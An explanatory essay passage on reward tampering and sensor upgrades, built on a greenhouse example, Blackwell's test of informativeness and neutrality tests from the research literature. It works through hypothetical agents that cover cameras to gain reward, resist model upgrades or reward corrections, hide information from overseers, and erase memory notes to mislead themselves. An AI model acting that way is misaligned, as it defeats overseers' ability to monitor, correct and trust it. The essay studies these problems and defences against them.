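reading → watering → plants → next reading → next reward

The upper path doesn't pass through a decision, so the result doesn't apply, although the lower path still gives the agent some reason to keep the reading accurate. If the reward function has a camera of its own, the paths separate:

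reward camera's reading → reward

agent's reading → watering → plants → reward camera's next reading → next reward

The difference matters even in a small example where an agent checks the same plants twice and can water them in between. The agent gains 1 for each quiet check and loses 0.2 for each watering. A plant's condition changes only if the agent waters it, and the errors in the two checks are independent.

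With one shared camera and no tampering, the agent expects 0.69 per plant from the first check. It then waters the 31% of plants that raised an alarm, which leaves 6% of all the plants dry, and expects 0.796 from the second check after the deduction for water. Its total is 1.486. If it covers the lens with a picture for the first check only, it gets 1 for that check but has to water blindly. Its best option is then to water everything, which brings 0.70 from the second check and a total of 1.70. The picture adds 0.31 to the first check, and the lost information reduces the second by about 0.10. If the agent leaves the picture up for both checks, it gets 2.

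Now suppose that the reward function uses a separate camera with the same error rates. The agent can cover the reward camera for the first check without losing any information, which raises its total from 1.70 to 1.796. The agent's own camera now affects reward only through the agent's watering, which is the case the result covers. The agent also has reason to fit the new lens to its own camera, because doing so adds about 0.03, provided that the reward camera is uncovered for the second check.

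Even a pure incentive for information can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn what the user wants. The result also covers only the effects a reading has through the agent's own decisions. If the overseer uses a reading to decide something that affects the agent's utility, the agent may prefer a less informative one. In one case that Emmons and colleagues analyse, even an assistant that shares the human's goals may hide information, because the human would make more mistakes with complete information.

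### Rewards based on histories and beliefs

One way to remove the path is to stop basing reward on the latest reading. Everitt and colleagues examine two alternatives.

A history-based reward function, like Dewey's utility function, scores the entire record of actions and readings. If the agent's policy is deterministic, this record is enough to tell which policy it has followed so far. So if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is also a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid, this function would reward the agent for taking one step up and one to the right and then stopping, so the agent would have no reason to collect fakes.

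This proves that a safe reward function exists, but it doesn't help much in practice. Designers who already know the right policy could just program it. They want a reward function that detects when the task is finished and lets the agent work out how to finish it, which is much harder to write if the agent can influence the readings.

A belief-based reward function, which follows Hibbard's proposal, uses the agent's belief state instead of its sensor readings. The readings serve only to keep those beliefs accurate. In the grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can always clear it again, so a model that has learned to predict future readings can use the positions of the real diamonds even while fakes fill the view. Because the beliefs contain these positions, the function can reward real diamonds and ignore the fakes.

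The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may steer itself into a belief that the reward function misinterprets. The sensor readings must also reveal progress on the task at least sometimes, because a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. If a root disease never affected anything the greenhouse camera can see, training a model to predict the camera's output would give it no incentive to track the disease, and no reward function could detect the disease from the agent's beliefs.

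### Agents that protect their present model

The model that turns readings into beliefs is another weak point of belief-based rewards. It is the last stage of the perception pipeline, and designers will sometimes want to replace it.

Suppose the model describes each plant with two numbers, the probability that it is healthy followed by the probability that it is dry. It represents a plant that is 90% likely to be healthy as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function uses the first number as the reward. An updated model might assign the same probabilities but list them in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would then be 0.1, and the agent would get more reward by letting its plants dry out. Its preferred behaviour would reverse even though nothing in the greenhouse had changed. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and they show that its effect depends on how the agent plans.

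One kind of agent takes the change into account. Like the "realistic" agent that refuses to rewrite its goal, it evaluates the future by its present model and reward function but predicts that its later self will act on the new model. Its diagram contains this path:

action now → future model → future action → belief → reward

The agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, which could lead it to resist a legitimate upgrade. But if the designers also changed the reward function to match the new order of the numbers, the upgrade would no longer threaten the agent's objective, and the agent would not need to resist it.

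The other kind of agent ignores the change and plans as if its present model would choose all its future actions. Its diagram has no path from an action through a future model to reward, so it has no instrumental goal to influence that model. It won't block an upgrade, but it also has no reason to ask for one or to protect the model from damage. For both kinds of agent, the analysis assumes that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

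Another version of the grid, in which the reward function changes, shows the difference in behaviour. The agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards gathering rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that plans for the change avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that does not plan for the change neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and ends up gathering diamonds as the designers intended.

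Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one kind for every purpose. The choice depends on whether protecting the component from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Designers may also make the choice without noticing. Citing earlier analyses, they suggest that some versions of the standard learning algorithm SARSA may naturally plan for such changes, while Q-learning, also standard, may ignore them.

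### Leaving the sensor out of the calculation

Designers can change which effects of an action count towards the agent's objective, instead of changing what the reward function uses. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts with the idea of delicate state, a part of the world for which a good reward is hard to write and which deliberate interference can easily harm. Its main example is people's preferences, and a reward mechanism also qualifies.

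For each action a, the agent calculates the utility it would get if the delicate state Z developed as it would have under some default action, while the rest of the world responded to a as usual. This removes every path from the action through Z to utility, so the agent has no instrumental goal to control Z.

One example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. By that calculation, pushing gains nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it didn't plan.

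In the greenhouse, the agent gains nothing from the picture under this method. It calculates that a check will bring 0.69 with or without the picture, because the calculation uses the camera as it would have been by default. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing from the new lens. If the reward function has its own camera, designers can treat only that camera's setting as delicate, so that the agent still has a reason to improve the camera it uses for watering.

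Designers need to choose the default carefully. Farquhar and colleagues offer three versions, in which the delicate state develops as it would under a trusted policy, changes by a fixed rule, or stays as it is. Suppose the designers choose the last one and a leaf falls over the lens. The agent now plans as if the camera will stay covered whatever it does. It has no reason to remove the leaf, and it can stop watering because every check will be quiet anyway. In the ice cream example, making the best of an accident is usually harmless, but here the agent would be exploiting a fault that it should report.

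The method also makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation of systems that recommend articles to users. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. A camera isn't stable either, since it gathers dust if nobody has a reason to clean it.

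The framework is useful partly because it unifies earlier proposals. For example, an agent that judges the future by its present reward function is in effect holding a delicate part of the world fixed. But the effects are hard to estimate. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine them, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how the world works.

### Cutting off future rewards

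Covering a camera usually takes effort first and pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this delay to remove the incentive. They train the agent to maximise only

reward for this step + approval for this step

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It must not depend on the action's actual results, because that could bring back the incentive for long-term schemes.

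In the diagram for an ordinary agent, the agent can have control incentives over every state and reward until the end of the task. The short-sighted agent can have them only over the current state, reward and approval. If a short-sighted greenhouse agent taped up the picture, the quiet checks that came later wouldn't count towards its objective, so it would do this only if the overseer approved.

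The benefits of a new lens come later too, so the agent will fit one only if the overseer expects it to be worthwhile. The method therefore leaves the overseer to decide which changes are upgrades, and the diagram shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. The method also can't prevent tampering that benefits the agent within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on tasks including one in which an agent can block a camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the same task but replaced ideal approval with approval learned from examples. In short trial runs, the agents rarely did what the designers intended, although they didn't return to systematic camera-blocking.

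### Where the diagram comes from

All these results depend on the diagram being correct. If the designers leave out an arrow, they may wrongly conclude that a harmful incentive doesn't exist. The 2019 paper on incentives mentions a real case, a version of Super Mario in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. Someone drawing a diagram of that game would be unlikely to add an arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score.

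The choice of variables can also change whether an action counts as tampering. Suppose the greenhouse agent paints dry leaves green. If the designers say the camera should measure how dry the plants are, the paint breaks the link between that feature and the reading, which is tampering. If they say it should measure leaf colour, the link is intact, and the agent has only exploited a badly chosen reward, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

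Sometimes a fixed diagram can't represent the change at all. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams are poorly suited to cases where an earlier event determines the structure of a later part of the graph. Many upgrades are like this. An agent that installs a soil probe adds a new variable and new arrows, so the designers would have to draw the possible probe into the diagram before the agent thought of it. A diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. In the shared camera example, it shows one reason to tamper and one reason not to, but you need the numbers to see that the first is about three times as strong.

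A partial remedy is to derive the diagram from experiments. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) says that modellers often assume a diagram without much justification. It proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it 70% of the time. If the experimenters make the cheese more likely to be on the left and let the mouse learn this, it starts going left, so they can conclude that it chooses its direction to get the cheese.

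Designers could test the greenhouse agent in the same way by retraining it with a reward that doesn't depend on the alarms. If the new agent leaves the lens alone, the old one was probably covering the lens to get the reward. The designers would still have to choose in advance which variables to measure, so they wouldn't discover the path involving paint if they had never thought of it.

A trained system often can't adapt to a new reward without retraining, so Kenton and colleagues usually treat the whole training process as the agent, rather than the policy it produces. If the diagram has no path through the camera setting, training gives the system no reason to tamper, but the finished system might still do so because of habits or goals it picked up in some other way.

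Researchers continue to extend these diagrams. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the safety problems that researchers have modelled with this family of methods. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), an agent built on a language model first constructs a causal influence diagram of its task, then consults it when choosing what to do and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect the diagram, and the agent may notice a harmful effect that its designers didn't foresee. But if the agent overlooks that one of its actions changes a log, its diagram will show no incentive to tamper with that log, and anyone who checks only the diagram will miss that effect too.

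## The information test for an upgrade

A causal influence diagram can show whether an agent stands to gain from changing its camera, but not whether the change would improve the camera. Statisticians have a test for that, which counts a change as an upgrade if the new signal is at least as informative as the old one about whatever the designers want to measure. The test uses only the sensor's readings, not the agent's goals, so designers can apply it to an agent they don't understand or trust, as long as they know how the sensor behaves before and after the change.

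### Reproducing the old readings from the new

The usual definition of "at least as informative" comes from the statistician David Blackwell. A new signal is at least as informative as an old one if someone who sees only the new signal could produce the old one by adding noise. This requires a rule that gives the probability of each old reading for each new one. The rule must be the same in every state of the world, because the person applying it doesn't know which state they are in.

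Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes the condition with matrices. Let P list the new signal's probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each reading, and let Q do the same for the old signal. The new signal is at least as informative if there is a matrix M, made up of probabilities with each row adding up to 1, such that

P × M = Q

For the greenhouse camera, this comes down to two equations. Let a be the chance of turning a new alarm into an old alarm, and b the chance of turning a new silence into an old alarm. To imitate the present camera, the owner of the new lens needs

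0.95 × a + 0.05 × b = 0.80 (dry plants)

0.05 × a + 0.95 × b = 0.10 (healthy plants)

The solution is a ≈ 0.84 and b ≈ 0.06. The lens therefore passes the test, because the owner could recreate the old camera exactly by ignoring 16% of alarms at random and treating 6% of silences as alarms.

The higher threshold fails the test because recreating the present camera's readings from it would require a ≈ 1.53, which isn't a probability. The present camera can't recreate the higher threshold's readings either, since that would require b ≈ −0.05. The taped picture also fails. Anyone can reproduce its constant output by ignoring the camera, but no amount of noise can turn that output into readings that depend on the plants.

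*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) derives a shortcut for comparing two signals when there are two states and each signal has two possible readings. The shortcut uses the probability of one of the states after each reading. The more informative signal is the one whose higher probability is at least as high as the other signal's, and whose lower probability is at least as low.

| Camera | Chance that a plant is dry after an alarm | Chance that a plant is dry after no alarm |
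|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| New lens | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Higher threshold | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Taped picture | never sounds | 0.30 |

With the new lens, an alarm is stronger evidence of a problem, and silence is stronger evidence that there isn't one. The higher threshold also makes an alarm stronger evidence, but it makes silence weaker evidence.

### Good's theorem

The main argument for the test is that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected score, a point already used in the case for well-chosen goals. The statistician I. J. Good published it as a theorem in 1967, but others had the idea earlier. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

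The proof is short. Let u(a, h) be the value of act a in state h, and let e be a possible result of the observation. The part of an act's expected value that comes from result e is

g(a, e) = Σₕ P(h) × P(e | h) × u(a, h)

Someone who doesn't look has to use the same act whatever the result would have been. The best they can expect is

maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

Someone who looks can choose a different act for each result, and can expect

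Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e)

For each result, the act that is best for that result does at least as well as the single act the first person chose. So the total over all results from choosing the best act for each one is at least as large as the total from the single act. The two totals are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result.

Suppose that watering a healthy plant costs 1 and neglecting a dry one costs 5. With the present camera, the expected costs per plant are:

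| Reading | Water | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| No alarm | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Without the camera, an agent can water every plant, for 0.70 per plant, or none, for 1.50. With the camera, it can water only the plants that trigger an alarm, for 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37. The camera therefore saves 0.33 per plant compared with watering every plant.

The same reasoning applies when one camera replaces another. The owner of the new camera can always recreate the old camera's readings and follow whatever rule worked best with those readings, so the new camera can't leave the owner worse off.

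The theorem applies only to free information, and Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that "free" means without loss of time or opportunities as well as money. Skyrms adds that looking must not change the thing observed, which rules out striking a match to make sure it is dry. The decision-maker must also expect to learn from the result and act on it rationally.

### Two sets of costs

The table below shows each camera's lowest expected cost per plant, first with the costs above and then with the two swapped.

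| Camera | Needless watering 1, neglected dry plant 5 | Needless watering 5, neglected dry plant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| New lens | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Higher threshold | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Taped picture | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The lens is better than the present camera under both sets of costs. The higher threshold is much worse than the present camera under the first set but better under the second, so the test doesn't settle whether it is an improvement.

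Under the first set of costs, a plant is worth watering if the chance that it is dry exceeds one in six (about 17%). With the higher threshold, that chance is still 18% when the camera raises no alarm, so the agent should water every plant and the camera is useless. Under the second set, a plant is worth watering only if the chance exceeds five in six (about 83%). An alarm from the present camera raises the chance to only 77%, so the present camera is useless, but an alarm at the higher threshold raises it enough to justify watering.

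Blackwell's theorem generalises this pattern. One signal is at least as informative as another if and only if it is at least as good for every possible decision. So no choice of costs could make the lens worse than the present camera, and if neither of two signals can imitate the other, each is better for some decision. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with extending it to more states and gave a new proof that also covered signals with infinitely many readings.

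The hard part is to show that a signal that is at least as good for every decision can also imitate the other one. Börgers shows this with an imaginary game in which one player chooses a way to act on the old signal, trying to make the new signal look worse, and the other chooses noise to add to the new signal to prevent this. If the new signal is at least as good for every decision, the second player has one choice of noise that works against everything the first player might try. Suppose that, in some state, this noise made a reading more likely than it was under the old signal. The first player could then win by choosing a rule that loses only on that reading in that state. So no reading is more likely than before, and since the probabilities add up to 1, none is less likely either, which means the noisy signal matches the old one exactly.

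The result of the test can depend on which camera the agent starts with. If the designers have already raised the threshold, the new lens no longer passes, because an alarm at the higher threshold is slightly stronger evidence than an alarm with the new lens (0.91 against 0.89). If the penalty were 10 for a needless watering and 1 for a neglected plant, the higher threshold would do better, with an average penalty of 0.29 per plant against 0.30. This tiny advantage in an unusual case is enough to stop the lens from counting as an upgrade.

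### When two signals can't be ranked

With more than two states, the test becomes very strict. Suppose that plants can be healthy, thirsty or parched. One camera raises an alarm for 0% of healthy plants, 50% of thirsty ones and 100% of parched ones, and another for 49%, 50% and 52%. The second camera is nearly worthless, but its alarm rates can't be reproduced from the first camera's output. To match them for healthy and parched plants, the first camera's owner would have to report an alarm after 49% of silences and 52% of alarms, which gives 50.5% for thirsty plants instead of 50%. Blackwell used an example of this kind to show that a tiny change in the probabilities can make a ranking fail. Designers who estimate alarm rates from a few hundred plants will make larger errors than that, so they could rarely be sure that a real sensor passes.

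One remedy is to consider fewer kinds of decisions. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers only decisions where the states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions are more valuable in higher states. Choosing how much to water a plant is one example, since drier plants benefit more from water. The Lehmann order lets the noise differ between states within certain limits, and it ranks the good camera above the nearly worthless one. It can't rank the higher threshold, because both sets of greenhouse costs describe decisions of this kind, and the higher threshold is better under one set and worse under the other.

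Another remedy is to give each camera a single score, such as how much it reduces uncertainty on average. The present camera provides 0.35 bits of information about whether a plant is dry, while the higher threshold provides only 0.24. Such a score always produces a ranking, but an agent for which needless watering is very harmful would still do better with the higher threshold. Because a sensor can be more informative on average but worse for a particular agent, Blackwell's test requires the better sensor to be at least as good for every decision.

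### Processing, compression and privacy

Software that processes a reading after the camera takes it can't add any information about the plants. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (2016) calls results of this kind data-processing inequalities. This limit follows from Blackwell's definition, because a filter or parser produces its output from its input alone, so anyone who has the input and the program can recreate the output.

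But many people use processed readings because they can't analyze the originals. Suppose an overseer has pictures of 1,000 plants and time to visit 100 of the plants, but no time to study the pictures. If she picks plants at random, she finds about 30 dry ones. If software turns the pictures into alarms and she visits only plants with an alarm, she finds about 77. The pictures contain all the information in the alarms, but she has no time to extract it. With the higher threshold she would find about 91, slightly more than the 89 she would find with the new lens. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this idea by measuring information relative to what a reader can compute. By that measure, processing can create usable information, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message.

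Designers can meet this objection by asking agents to keep the original when they add the processed version. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that observing two things is more informative than observing one of them alone, so an upgrade that adds a list of alarms to the pictures passes the test. The upgrade would fail if the agent then deleted the pictures, unless the list preserved everything they revealed about the states that matter.

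Compression is legitimate if it preserves the information needed to answer the designers' questions, as a properly computed belief state does. An agent could reduce a large picture of a plant to one number, the probability that the plant is dry, and still pass the test. It would fail if the designers also wanted to know about pests. Designers therefore have to list the questions the sensor should answer before they apply the test.

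Whether a privacy filter passes the test also depends on what the designers care about. Suppose the greenhouse agent blurs workers' faces before it stores a picture. If the designers care only about the plants, nothing relevant is lost. If they also want to know who was in the greenhouse, the blur fails the test, even though the workers may be entitled to it. Good's theorem gives no weight to the workers' interests unless whoever uses the pictures cares about them. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, discusses a similar conflict between the principle that people should use all their evidence and anti-discrimination rules about an applicant's sex. In such cases the test can identify what the change removes, but the people in charge must decide whether to remove it.

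They should be careful about what they leave off the list. If the list contains only the condition of the plants, the agent could erase every trace of its own visits to the camera and still pass the test.

### Better sensors that serve a reader worse

Passing the test guarantees only that a good way to use the new readings exists. Suppose someone fits the new lens but wires the alarm backwards, so it sounds for 5% of dry plants and 95% of healthy ones. The readings are as informative as correctly wired ones, because anyone can swap them back. But a valve that opens whenever the alarm sounds would now water most of the healthy plants and neglect most of the dry ones. With the first set of costs, this would cost 2.09 per plant instead of 0.11. Anyone who reads the alarm therefore has to know about the change, and any program that uses the readings has to change too.

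Replacing a camera with a better one can also make the sensors less informative as a group. Suppose the greenhouse has one camera with the new lens and one old camera, and their errors are independent. If a needless watering counts as a loss of 5 and a neglected plant as a loss of 1, using both cameras reduces the loss to 0.09 per plant. Now the agent replaces the old camera with one that has the new lens but always makes the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because both run the same faulty software. The second camera then adds no information, and the loss rises to 0.19. Blackwell proved that a more informative signal remains more informative when combined with another signal, but only if that other signal is independent of both signals being compared. Where errors may be shared, designers should compare everything a reader had before the change with everything they will have after it.

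Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which a reader can't tell exactly which reading they got. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and the reader can judge its position only to within one step. They can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is odd, or for the same bet on even. Before they look, odd and even are equally likely, so they should decline both bets. If they look while the hand is at 53, they can only narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they buy the even bet and lose. They would buy the losing bet wherever the hand was, and they know this in advance, so they do better not to look.

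Good's proof rules this out by assuming that the possible things a reader might learn don't overlap. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether this assumption correctly describes a glance at a clock. They also argue that a person whose dislike of risk breaks the usual rules of expected utility may reasonably turn down free evidence. They defend a weaker principle, that it is always rational to let your action depend on the true answer to a question if you can do so for free. A machine that detected the clock hand's exact position could place the right bet every time, even if its owner never learned the position. In the greenhouse, a poorly marked dial might work well for an automatic valve even if it served a hurried overseer badly.

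### When a helpful assistant hides information

Good's theorem is about one person making a choice, so it doesn't contradict Emmons and colleagues' finding that an assistant may have to hide information from a human whose goals it shares. Their model defines interference in Blackwell's terms. An assistant's action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a strictly more informative reading whatever the human did.

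In one of the paper's examples, the best assistant makes a clear upgrade by turning a machine's logging back on before installing some software. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't, or do nothing. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the human runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which raises the expected value to 0.5.

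In another example, a human asks an assistant for a list of the ten available versions of a program and picks one to install. The human gains 1 if that version is compatible with the other software on the machine and nothing if it isn't. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible, and it can only hide versions from the list. If it hides the incompatible ones, any version the human picks will work, but if it hides nothing, the human has to guess. So every optimal pair of policies involves hiding versions, although someone who had the full list could easily have recreated the shorter one.

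The assistant's incentive to interfere comes from its private knowledge. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. It can take the more informative action, and the human can add noise if that would be useful. The need also disappears if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this resolves the problem in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

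A second incentive arises when the assistant wants to learn what the human prefers. Suppose a human must choose between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later choose between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips on the human's behalf. If the assistant makes one of the first two falsely appear to have graphics chips, the human's choice reveals which kind they prefer. The incentive disappears if the human can tell the assistant their preference, or if they have agreed on a code in which the human's choice between two ordinary machines signals that preference, though few people would choose a computer that way.

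The third incentive comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues model a human who usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. The human chooses between two settings for a command, where the worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual reveals the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better. The human's choice has an expected value of 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because the human makes more mistakes when the manual shows that the better setting is worth only 1.

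This supports short summaries less than it may seem to, since the calculation doesn't count the effort of reading a long document. The advantage also depends on how error-prone the human is. If the human is ten times less sensitive to differences in value, the manual does better, at 2.60 against 2.39. An assistant that hides details to prevent mistakes therefore needs a lot of information about how its user makes them.

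Emmons and colleagues recover a version of Good's theorem by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions. If the human knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, the human can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible, so the assistant isn't interfering at the policy level. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference at this level. Roughly, they choose from the optimal policies the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the world. Any more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal, because the human could add the missing noise, but it would leave the human even less uncertain, so no such policy exists.

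By this standard, an agent may even replace a sensor's reading with its own estimate. In another of their examples, a human's thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm. An assistant with better information overwrites the number with its estimate. The original reading is lost, but a human who knows the policy learns more from the estimate than they would have from the reading. Without knowing the policy, the human can't distinguish a good estimate from an invented number. The theorem also requires the human to respond optimally, so the second and third incentives can still lead to interference at the policy level.

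To measure the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products and the human chooses from the rest, usually preferring those with a higher first number. The assistant does best to hide the products whose second number it expects to be lowest. Each result is an average over 30,000 games.

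When the assistant had no private information, every extra product it hid lowered the average score. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding products, up to a point, because the human couldn't use what they knew about a hidden product. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which effectively made the choice for the human, even though it could see the second number for only two products. More rational humans made better use of their own information, so hiding too many products lowered the score. These results come from a single game with simulated humans who draw no conclusions from what the assistant hides.

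Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. Suppose the greenhouse agent has a soil probe that shows some of the camera's alarms are false. If the agent deletes those alarms, the overseer can't tell whether it has removed false alarms or hidden dry plants. If it keeps them on the list but marks them as doubtful, the overseer can ignore the marks and recover the original list, so the change passes the test.

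## The test of neutrality between answers

A sensor can carry a lot of information and still mislead its reader, as the alarm wired backwards did. A fourth view is therefore that a change to the perception pipeline should be judged by its effect on the reader's conclusions. The change is tampering if the agent can predict beforehand that it will push those conclusions in a particular direction. The greenhouse agent may replace the camera if it can't tell which way the new pictures will move the overseer's opinion, but not if it can predict that they will make the plants look healthier than they are.

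The test should count only shifts in the overseer's opinion of the plants that come through the perception pipeline, with the condition of the plants held fixed. An agent that waters every plant can also predict that the overseer will think better of them, but watering them is its job, so the test has to leave that effect out.

### What makes an inquiry biased

Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, gives the idea an exact form. He imagines someone who wants to believe that their colleagues like them, whether or not it is true, and who looks for a way to investigate that will probably bring good news. An inquiry is biased towards a claim if the expected value of

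later support for the claim − present support for the claim

is positive. It is biased against the claim if the value is negative, and unbiased if it is zero. "Support" here means how probable the evidence makes the claim, and the person works out the expected value before starting.

An inquiry that settles whether a claim is true is unbiased. If the claim has probability x, there is a chance x that its probability rises by 1 − x and a chance 1 − x that it falls by x, so the expected change is x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0.

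Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that a reader who knows how they chose the books will allow for it. Jurors who have heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because they knew the prosecutor would present the damaging facts. If the case is weaker than they expected, it even counts in the defendant's favour. Similarly, an alert reader of a one-sided book will move towards its conclusion only if the book is more convincing than they expected, and they can't think in advance that this is likely.

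The mathematics behind this is the law of total probability. The probability that someone gives a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities they might give it later, weighted by how likely each one is. For an overseer who knows the present greenhouse camera, the average is

0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.087 = 0.30

An alarm raises the overseer's credence that a plant is dry, and silence lowers it, but on average it stays at 0.30.

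Stopping at a convenient moment doesn't get round this. Salow considers someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and who tosses it until heads are ahead. They are sure to get more heads than tails, but 50 heads and 49 tails are better evidence for a fair coin. A convenient stopping point can still help an agent that wants one particular result. Suppose the agent wants the overseer's credence to fall below 0.10. One picture achieves this 69% of the time. If the agent keeps taking pictures until it succeeds, and the overseer sees them all, its chance of success q still has to satisfy

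0.30 ≤ 0.10 × q + 1 × (1 − q)

so it can't exceed 78%. The other cases leave the overseer more worried than before, which balances the average. Salow accepts that motivated inquiries of this kind count as unbiased.

### Readers who know and readers who don't

The averaging argument assumes that the reader knows how the sensor behaves. An overseer who hasn't heard about a change will go on treating an alarm as a 77% chance that the plant is dry, and silence as a 9% chance. If the new alarm rate is a, their average credence will be

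0.774 × a + 0.087 × (1 − a)

The table compares this overseer with one who knows the new error rates.

| Camera | Alarm rate | Expected credence, informed | Expected credence, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 31% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| New lens | 32% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Higher threshold | 16.4% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Taped picture | 0% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Whether a change is neutral therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is disclosed, as in Emmons and colleagues' result on assistants whose policy is known. Raising a threshold is neutral if everyone knows about it, but doing so secretly makes it look as if only 200 of a thousand plants are dry.

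Even the new lens fails the test slightly if nobody announces it, because the uninformed overseer will think about 307 plants are dry instead of 300. Designers could allow small shifts, but an agent might then make many small changes that all shift the overseer's estimate in the same direction. It is safer to require an announcement, which takes little effort and removes the shift completely.

Some readers are programs, and a valve controller with 0.77 and 0.09 written into its code will keep using those numbers until someone changes the code.

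### Arranging evidence and forgetting

Salow sets aside three ways of steering one's own beliefs. The first relies on known irrationality. Someone could print the arguments for a claim in a clean font and those against it in Comic Sans. They would probably end up more convinced, but the evidence would be no stronger. In the second, the person's own action is evidence, as when a decision to smoke makes lung cancer more likely. The third relies on forgetting. Someone could ask a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, and then forget having asked.

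Salow excludes the last case because the person is no longer aware of what they did when the evidence arrives. The case matters little for people, who can't forget on demand, but an agent that controls its own memory could tape the picture over the lens today and delete its note about the picture tonight. Tomorrow its planner, not knowing about the picture, would conclude from each quiet check that a plant is dry with probability 0.09.

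An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs could have a reason to do this. Designers who use the neutrality test should therefore count the agent's later self among the readers and log sensor changes in a record the agent can't edit.

### Mistakes about one's own evidence

The argument against biased inquiry also depends on people being able to tell what evidence they have. Salow calls this the access principle, which holds that you can always determine from your evidence whether or not something is part of it.

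Many philosophers reject the principle. They hold that someone who looks at a red wall in good light learns that the wall is red, while someone who looks at a white wall under a red lamp learns only that it looks red, and can't tell that they have learned less. Salow shows how to exploit this view. You ask a friend who knows whether you are popular to paint a white wall red if you are, and to shine a red light on it if you aren't. When you look at the wall, you get conclusive evidence that you are popular if you are, and no evidence at all if you aren't, so looking can't make you less confident that you are popular.

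Salow thinks it obvious that nobody could reassure themselves in this way, and concludes that the access principle must be true after all. He also shows that, under some idealising assumptions such as no forgetting, the principle rules out biased inquiry, and any exception to the principle would make such inquiry possible.

Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, reverses this reasoning. He argues that if people can learn facts about the outside world by looking, and revise their beliefs by the usual rule of probability, then they can sometimes bias their own inquiries while remaining perfectly rational. Das defines bias more strictly than Salow does, counting a way of revising beliefs as biased towards a claim only if it is certain to raise the person's credence in that claim.

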